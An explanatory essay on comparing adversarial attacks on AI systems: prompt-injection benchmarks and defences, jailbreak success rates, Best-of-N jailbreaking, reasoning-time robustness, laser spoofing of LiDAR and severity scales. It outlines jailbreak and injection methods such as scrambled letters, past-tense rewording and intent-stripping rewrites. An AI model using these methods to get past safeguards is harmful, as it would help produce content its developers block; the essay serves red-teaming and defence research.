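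Adaptive tests are more informative but harder to repeat. Ma and colleagues object that people helped devise many of the strongest attacks, so another team can't reproduce the evaluation or run it on a large scale. Their automated attacker is a compromise between informativeness and repeatability. Against PIGuard, the fixed attack never succeeded, but six rounds of adaptation reached a 28.0% success rate on GPT-4o-mini. Nasr and colleagues' search reached between 49% and 71% on four other models. It allowed up to 800 queries and showed the attacker the filter's verdict. The models and scenarios differ, but much of the increase probably comes from the stronger attacker.

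Some defences remained effective in AutoDojo. CaMeL, which tracks where information comes from and restricts what the agent may do with it, was the most effective overall, but on four of five models it reduced the number of completed user tasks more than any other defence. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use, let through 7.7% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini and reduced usefulness by at most 7 points. The attacker had only six rounds, so these success rates could rise with a more persistent one.

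The average attack success rate also depends on the mix of user tasks. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document asked, but 17.3% when the user specified the action and its details. The same defence would score worse on a benchmark with more open-ended requests.

An automated attacker's strength depends on the language model that runs it. If researchers replace that model with a better one, a defence's score can get worse even though neither the defence nor the agent has changed.

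### Closed models that change without notice

Anyone can download RobustBench's models, so a researcher can repeat a test years later. Rando and colleagues argue that research on closed language models has lost this advantage. Providers often update these models without announcing it, and the product may include filters that outsiders can't see. If a jailbreak works on 60% of requests in March and 10% in June, the provider may have made the model more robust, added a filter or simply blocked that wording.

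After Andy Zou and colleagues published their transferable strings in 2023, the strings soon stopped working on some closed models. Schwinn and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies can tell whether the models became more robust in general. The same problem affects judges, because a closed model that grades answers can change between two studies.

Many recent studies use named model versions, which helps, but a provider may withdraw an old version or change the filters around it. Rando and colleagues conclude that researchers can't reliably tell whether defences are improving. They wrote in their 2025 draft that the problems were "getting harder to solve and to evaluate", and the title of the 2026 version says that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress".

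### The case for simpler objectives

Schwinn and colleagues propose splitting the problem into measurable parts. A typical jailbreak study collects many kinds of harmful request, optimises an attack toward a stand-in goal such as making the model begin with "Sure", and has a judge assess the result. The choices made at each step can change the score.

One of their alternatives is a narrow set of requests, such as instructions to use slurs, where detecting success is much easier than judging harm in general. In another, researchers train a model to reveal a key only when it receives a secret input. They know a successful attack exists, so an attack method that fails to find it has a measurable weakness. This would test attack methods well but provide little evidence about a product's safety. The secret input would also need careful design, because if it were as random as a good password, every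 method would fail equally.

They also want companies to offer researchers fixed versions of closed models for a guaranteed period, and call for public leaderboards with standard code. Until then, they recommend more work on open models, including small ones, which nobody yet knows how to make robust.

The main objection to simplified tests is that real problems are messy. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can miss simple weaknesses. For example, people found that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. A test of the model alone also leaves out the filters and account checks that a real attacker has to get past.

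Rando and colleagues answer that a paper demonstrating a dangerous weakness in a real product can be valuable without an exact definition of harm, but a paper claiming scientific progress needs a problem on which others can check the claim. This seems right. RobustBench provides such a problem, and the best robust accuracy on its main track rose from about 67% in 2021 to 75% in Bunzel's snapshot, so progress there is slow but measurable. However, that progress is only on tiny images with a limit on how much each pixel can change, not on real road signs.

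Another reply is that several imperfect defences together may make successful attacks rare enough. Suppose each of three filters misses one attack in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three, but if they tend to miss the same attacks, as many as one in ten could. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still succeeded when they combined several filters, which suggests that the mistakes are far from independent. Even at one in a thousand, an attacker who can keep trying will probably succeed eventually, so layers help most where failed attempts have consequences, such as the provider closing the attacker's account.

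Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems have protected users. But they are concerned that outsiders can't rigorously test systems that are complex and secret, so nobody can check how rare the failures are.

The paper also distinguishes average from worst-case security. Newer models resist more attacks, but most still produce harmful answers under some attack. Its title overstates the case, though. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the expert work needed to break a model rose from ten minutes to seven hours between two models, which is progress of a kind even though both failed. A benchmark that records only whether an attack eventually succeeds would not show this progress.

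### Why similar scores can mean different things

Under attack, the best model in Bunzel's snapshot mislabels about 25% of pictures, and an agent with PIGuard obeys 28% of the commands in AutoDojo. These figures are hard to compare because the attackers had different access and different limits on effort. The image attacker knew every weight and ran four standard attacks, while the AutoDojo attacker saw only a count of successes and had six rounds. There is no agreed way to convert one kind of effort into the other, and AutoDojo has no limit on wording equivalent to the 8/255 limit on pixel changes.

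The two percentages also measure different things. The 25% includes the 6.4% of pictures that the model mislabels without any attack. Among pictures the model would otherwise label correctly, the attack succeeds on about 20%. AutoDojo counts pairs of tasks, and HarmBench counts requests. A contest can count submissions or challenges, and the attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini is 1.4% of submissions but 100% of challenges.

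Both figures are minimum estimates of what an attacker could achieve, but RobustBench's is probably closer to the true value. Years of attempts by outsiders have rarely lowered its robust accuracy estimates by much. For PIGuard, a stronger search roughly doubled the attack success rate, and nobody knows how much higher it could go.

Attack success rates are hard to compare across benchmarks because each benchmark defines success differently. In RobustBench, an attack succeeds when the model mislabels a small image. In AgentDojo, success may mean that the agent sends money to a stranger, and in HarmBench, that the model gives an answer judged harmful. The performance lost to defenses is equally hard to compare, because a percentage point of accuracy on unaltered images isn't worth the same as a percentage point of completed user tasks.

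None of these digital benchmarks includes a camera, a loudspeaker or a moving vehicle, and none requires an attack to transfer from a surrogate model. A physical LiDAR test does include distance, aim and the sensor's protections. A laser attack that succeeds 30% of the time may therefore have overcome obstacles that were absent from the test of a jailbreak with a 90% success rate.

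## Attempts to measure different attacks on one scale

If a company could measure jailbreaks, injected commands and laser attacks on one scale, it would know which to work on first. Researchers have tried to base such a scale on the defender's computation, on the number of attempts, and on severity scores used in computer security.

### Attacker effort against the defender's computation

OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) examines whether a model resists attacks better when it reasons for longer. It mainly tested o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models that OpenAI has since replaced. It charts several attacks in the same way, with the computation the model spent on reasoning on the horizontal axis, the attacker's effort on the vertical axis, and colour showing how often the attack succeeded.

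In the simplest test, the model received an arithmetic problem and an instruction to ignore a marked stretch of text. The attacker controlled that stretch and succeeded if the model answered 42. The attacker could increase its effort by adding more worked examples that all ended in 42. More examples raised the success rate, but for any fixed number of examples, the rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

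Injected commands gave similar results. The model had to answer a factual question from a web page that contained both the answer and one or more commands to output the word "COMPROMISED". In most settings, the attack stopped working when the model did enough reasoning.

Longer reasoning had mixed results against jailbreaks. When the researchers applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 forbidden requests, the target's resistance improved almost steadily as it reasoned longer. But another language model that rewrote the requests succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned.

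Zaremba and colleagues attribute the difference to how clear the rules are. The arithmetic problem has one right answer, and it is clear which text the model should ignore, so longer reasoning gives it more chances to detect the trick. Content policies are more ambiguous. The rewriting model usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, which can leave a question that the policy allows. In a related test, a question about how to plagiarise became one about how people had plagiarised in the past. The model described copying without credit, and the automatic judge counted this as help with wrongdoing, though the researchers found nothing illegal in the answer. More reasoning can't help a model follow a rule that is unclear about what to do, and some of these "successes" may not have broken the developer's policy.

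A test with human attackers suggests that more reasoning can also help a model follow content policies. Forty people tried to get forbidden sexual, illegal, extremist or self-harm content from o1-preview, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, and the three middle levels differed little. The researchers reviewed these successes for severity, which probably removed many ambiguous cases.

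The charts look alike, but their vertical axes measure attacker effort in different units: tokens in one, queries in another, and optimisation steps or copies of a command in others. The results for altered images have no axis for attacker effort, because those tests used fixed sets of pictures.

The horizontal axis also has a problem, because an attacker can influence how long the model reasons. A "Think Less" prompt made o1-mini reason less and fail more often. At most settings, the attack also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops.

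### Why altered images gained less

OpenAI tested a version of o1 that accepts images on 200 photographs that other researchers had altered using surrogate models. In a follow-up, *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (October 2025), McDonald, Lei and colleagues point out that more reasoning reduced the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%.

According to the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), extra computation at inference improves robustness more when the attacked input resembles what the model saw in training. In one example, a model with no training on altered images described an altered photograph of a water bird as an abstract picture of a swimmer. A second model then classified the image from that description as "seashore", whether it reasoned a little or a lot.

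McDonald and colleagues tested the hypothesis on three related vision-language models with different amounts of training on altered images. A white-box attacker changed a picture until the model gave a chosen wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. The defender used extra computation by adding a statement of the correct answer to the prompt and repeating it. The table shows the average number of gradient steps the attacker needed.

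| Training on altered images | Limit per pixel value | No statement | Stated once | Stated five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |
| None | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Light | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |

At 16/255, the attack on the heavily trained model did not succeed within 100 steps. At 64/255, that model gained the most from the added text, in both number of steps and proportion, as RICH predicts. But about two-thirds of its gain came from the first statement, which gives the model new information as well as more text to process, so the experiment is weaker evidence about computation.

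They also asked the models to reason step by step about the 200 altered photographs. Accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points for the untrained model, 9.5 for the lightly trained one and 11 for the heavily trained one. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant, but with 200 photographs, gains of 6.5 and 9.5 points are too close to tell apart. A more convincing result is that a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters gained little from thousands of tokens of reasoning until the researchers retrained its image encoder on altered pictures.

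Later evidence from a stronger model fits this. Longer reasoning did not protect GPT-5.5 from O-Attack's misleading images.

### Counting attempts in text, images and sound

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, used the number of attempts to compare attacks through text, images and sound. Their method makes random changes to a harmful request until the model answers it or the attempts run out. For text, it scrambles letters and changes capitals. For images, it varies the font, colour and position of the written request. For sound, it varies the speed, pitch and background noise of a recording. People checked every answer that an automatic judge flagged as harmful.

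After 7,200 attempts on each of 159 requests, the success rates were as follows.

| Model | Text | Images | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (its Realtime version for sound) | 87% | 56% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49% | 25% | 59% |

GPT-4o was weakest on text and Gemini on sound. The rates also depend on how effective the random changes are, so the lower rates for images don't prove that the models handle images more safely.

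Hughes and colleagues found that success rose with the number of attempts $N$ roughly according to a power law:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model. Text attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. The left side of the formula therefore falls from 0.89 to 0.25, which gives $b \approx 0.28$ and $a \approx 3.2$. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the left side by about 0.53, so this curve predicts a success rate of 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000.

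Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the final results, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for sound. The forecasts were consistently too low for models whose final success rate was high.

Success rises slowly because the easy requests give way first, and the remaining ones need far more attempts.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that this doesn't produce a true power law. In his statistical model, the requests' chances of success per attempt roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so the exponent gradually rises with the number of attempts. That could explain why the earlier forecasts were sometimes too low. When fitted on up to 100 variations of each request, it predicted results for up to 10,000. He tested only open AI models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to their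 internal representation of the prompt, which a chatbot user can't do.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that adding an injected prompt changes the growth from polynomial to exponential. Biroli suspects that such a change comes from the limited size of the test set. Once only the few hardest requests remain unbroken, their share falls exponentially, even if a larger set would contain harder ones. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) offers another way to forecast from few attempts, and warns that the fitted values apply only to the chosen requests and test procedure.

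An attempt can also mean a new version of the prompt or another answer to the same prompt. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted successful prompts, the prompts worked again 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 answers to each request without changing the request. One judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, while phrase matching found at least one for all of them.

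### What attempts show on newer models

Attacks on newer models still succeed much more often when the attacker can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test in which strong injected commands succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The rate at 100 attempts was probably lower than that because some scenarios were much harder than others.

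The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment all failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

For jailbreaks, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that one attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. In a contest that month, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, but 26% of the participants succeeded at least once. The contest counts each user message as an attempt, so a jailbreak that takes ten messages counts as ten attempts.

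*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares a single persuasive message with an automated search that adapts to the model's answers. The message succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 and the search in 5.02%. On Fable 5.1, the rates were 7.63% and 8.75%. A whole search seems to count as one attempt, so the two attacks could have equal success rates despite a large difference in effort.

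Companies don't report the same figures. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 document on Opus 4.8 showed how injection success rose with repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection test for Gemini 3.

### Severity scores from computer security

Security teams already rate software flaws on a common scale from 0 to 10, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *VulStamp* (2025) describes it as a standard way to measure severity and decide what to fix first. In version 3, the score depends on how the attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user must do something. It also depends on how badly the attack damages confidentiality, integrity and availability, and whether the damage extends beyond the flawed component ("scope").

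*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) gave eight prompt injections scores from 5.9 to 9.3. Two of them differ only in their rating for scope, but one scores 8.2 ("high") and the other 9.3 ("critical"). Someone scoring an attack on an email assistant has to decide whether the assistant and the mailbox are one component or two, and that decision alone could move the score by a point.

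A laser attack on LiDAR is harder to score. An injection scores 7.5 if it is easy to carry out over a network, needs no privileges or user action, and seriously damages only integrity. A LiDAR attack with the same ratings for everything except the attacker's access scores 6.5 if classed as "adjacent", which requires being nearby, or 4.6 if classed as "physical", which requires touching or handling the device. "Adjacent" seems to fit better, but the category was mainly meant for local networks and short-range radio. The top rating for damage to integrity covers both a false bank transfer and a false obstacle on a motorway, so the score gives little information about injuries.

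The security organisation OWASP is developing an extension of CVSS for AI agents, with extra ratings for features such as autonomy and access to tools. These ratings may help score attacks that inject commands, but they are less relevant to attacks on a sensor.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale because companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. The scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Its levels are based on four measures (Quartz, 2026): how much capability the jailbreak adds, how broad that gain is, how easily someone could weaponize it, and how easily others could discover it.

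Unlike success rates, the scale distinguishes a jailbreak that unlocks one minor answer from a more serious one that unlocks a whole field. The ratings still depend on judgement, because the capability gained is larger for a novice than for an expert who could do the work anyway, and discoverability is partly a guess about what other people will try. The scale applies only to cyberattacks.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons for the proposal from CVSS and from EPSS, a separate system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a software flaw. A severe flaw that nobody exploits may be less urgent than a moderate one that attackers use every day.

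### Testing the units on all four attacks

None of the obvious units of effort works for all four attacks.

| Unit | Perturbation | Sensor spoofing | Command injection | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Leaves out trials on the attacker's own copy of the model | One pass of a vehicle may include dozens of scans | Thousands of agents may read one page | May mean a message, a conversation or a whole search |
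| FLOPs | Suits digital attacks | Ignores the laser | Almost none for handwritten text | None for a copied prompt |
| Money | Leaves out the risk of arrest for a sticker on a sign | Covers the equipment but not the risk of arrest | Covers posting the text, not whether an agent reads it | Covers queries, but a lost account is hard to price |
| Expert hours | Fall to almost none once someone shares the pattern | Include site surveys, which need different skills | Depend on how much the attacker knows about the victim's agent | Depend heavily on the expert and on what is already public |

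Suppose three outsiders each want to make the delivery vehicle stop once on an empty road. The figures are invented.

| Method | Passes needed | Computation | Money | Skilled hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | 5 | $10^{16}$ FLOPs | $40 | 30 |
| Laser | 2 | Almost none | $6,200 | 100 |
| Placard with a command | 4 | Almost none | $20 | 1 |

The laser needs the fewest passes but costs by far the most. It looks as easy as the placard when measured in FLOPs. A jailbreak doesn't fit in the table because the jailbreaker is the vehicle's operator and can tell the vehicle to stop.

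Money comes closest to a general unit, since it can cover computation, equipment and wages, but someone still has to put a price on arrest. In the earlier cost-per-success example, the roadside laser cost $875 per success after development, assuming a 1% risk of an arrest that would cost the attacker $50,000. The same attack would cost $250 for soldiers who face no risk of arrest. For someone who would pay $1 million to stay out of prison, it would cost $12,750, about 50 times as much as for the soldiers.

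Counting attempts works best for comparing similar attackers on the same system. After 6,000 attempts to inject commands failed in one test, Willison (2026) warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed. If the attempts were independent and similar, 6,000 failures would give 95% confidence that the success rate for that kind of attempt was below about 1 in 2,000, but would provide almost no information about other kinds.

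### One form filled in for four studies

A standard form can describe different attacks without a common unit. The form below describes one published experiment for each type of attack: McDonald and colleagues' wrong-answer attack at 64/255 for perturbation, Sato and colleagues' high-speed LiDAR tests for spoofing, OpenAI's web-page test for injection, and Best-of-N for jailbreaking. A dash means there is no entry from the experiment.

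| | Perturbation | Sensor spoofing | Command injection | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | White-box | Knowledge of the sensor, not the model | No weights needed | Outputs only |
| Entry point | Raw pixels | The LiDAR's light receiver | Text of a web page | Prompt, image or sound file |
| Limit | 64/255 per pixel value | Laser equipment and line of sight | Can add orders but not change existing text | Request must stay intelligible |
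| Budget | 100 gradient steps | A few seconds as the car approaches | Number of orders on the page | Up to 10,000 attempts for text, 7,200 for images and sound |
| Success test | Model outputs the chosen wrong word | Object disappears from the scan | Model outputs "COMPROMISED" | Judge, then human review |
| Transfer | – | No surrogate model | – | – |
| Physical grade | – | Component test at 60 km/h | – | – |

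The budget row has an entry in every column, but each is in a different unit. The limits are just as hard to compare. A change of 64/255 is about a quarter of a pixel's full range and can be plainly visible, but nobody can say whether it gives an attacker more or less freedom than adding text to a web page.

The transfer row is mostly empty for more than one reason. McDonald and colleagues computed each picture on the model they attacked and could have tested it on the other two. Hughes and colleagues found that requests that were hard to jailbreak on one model were usually hard on others, but this doesn't show whether a prompt that succeeds on one model works on another. Transfer between language or vision models doesn't apply to a laser that removes points from a LiDAR scan, and the closest equivalent is a test on other sensors.

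Some of the physical cells would be easy to fill. Hughes and colleagues sent their recordings to the models as files, so a first test would need only a loudspeaker, a microphone and the recordings that had already worked.
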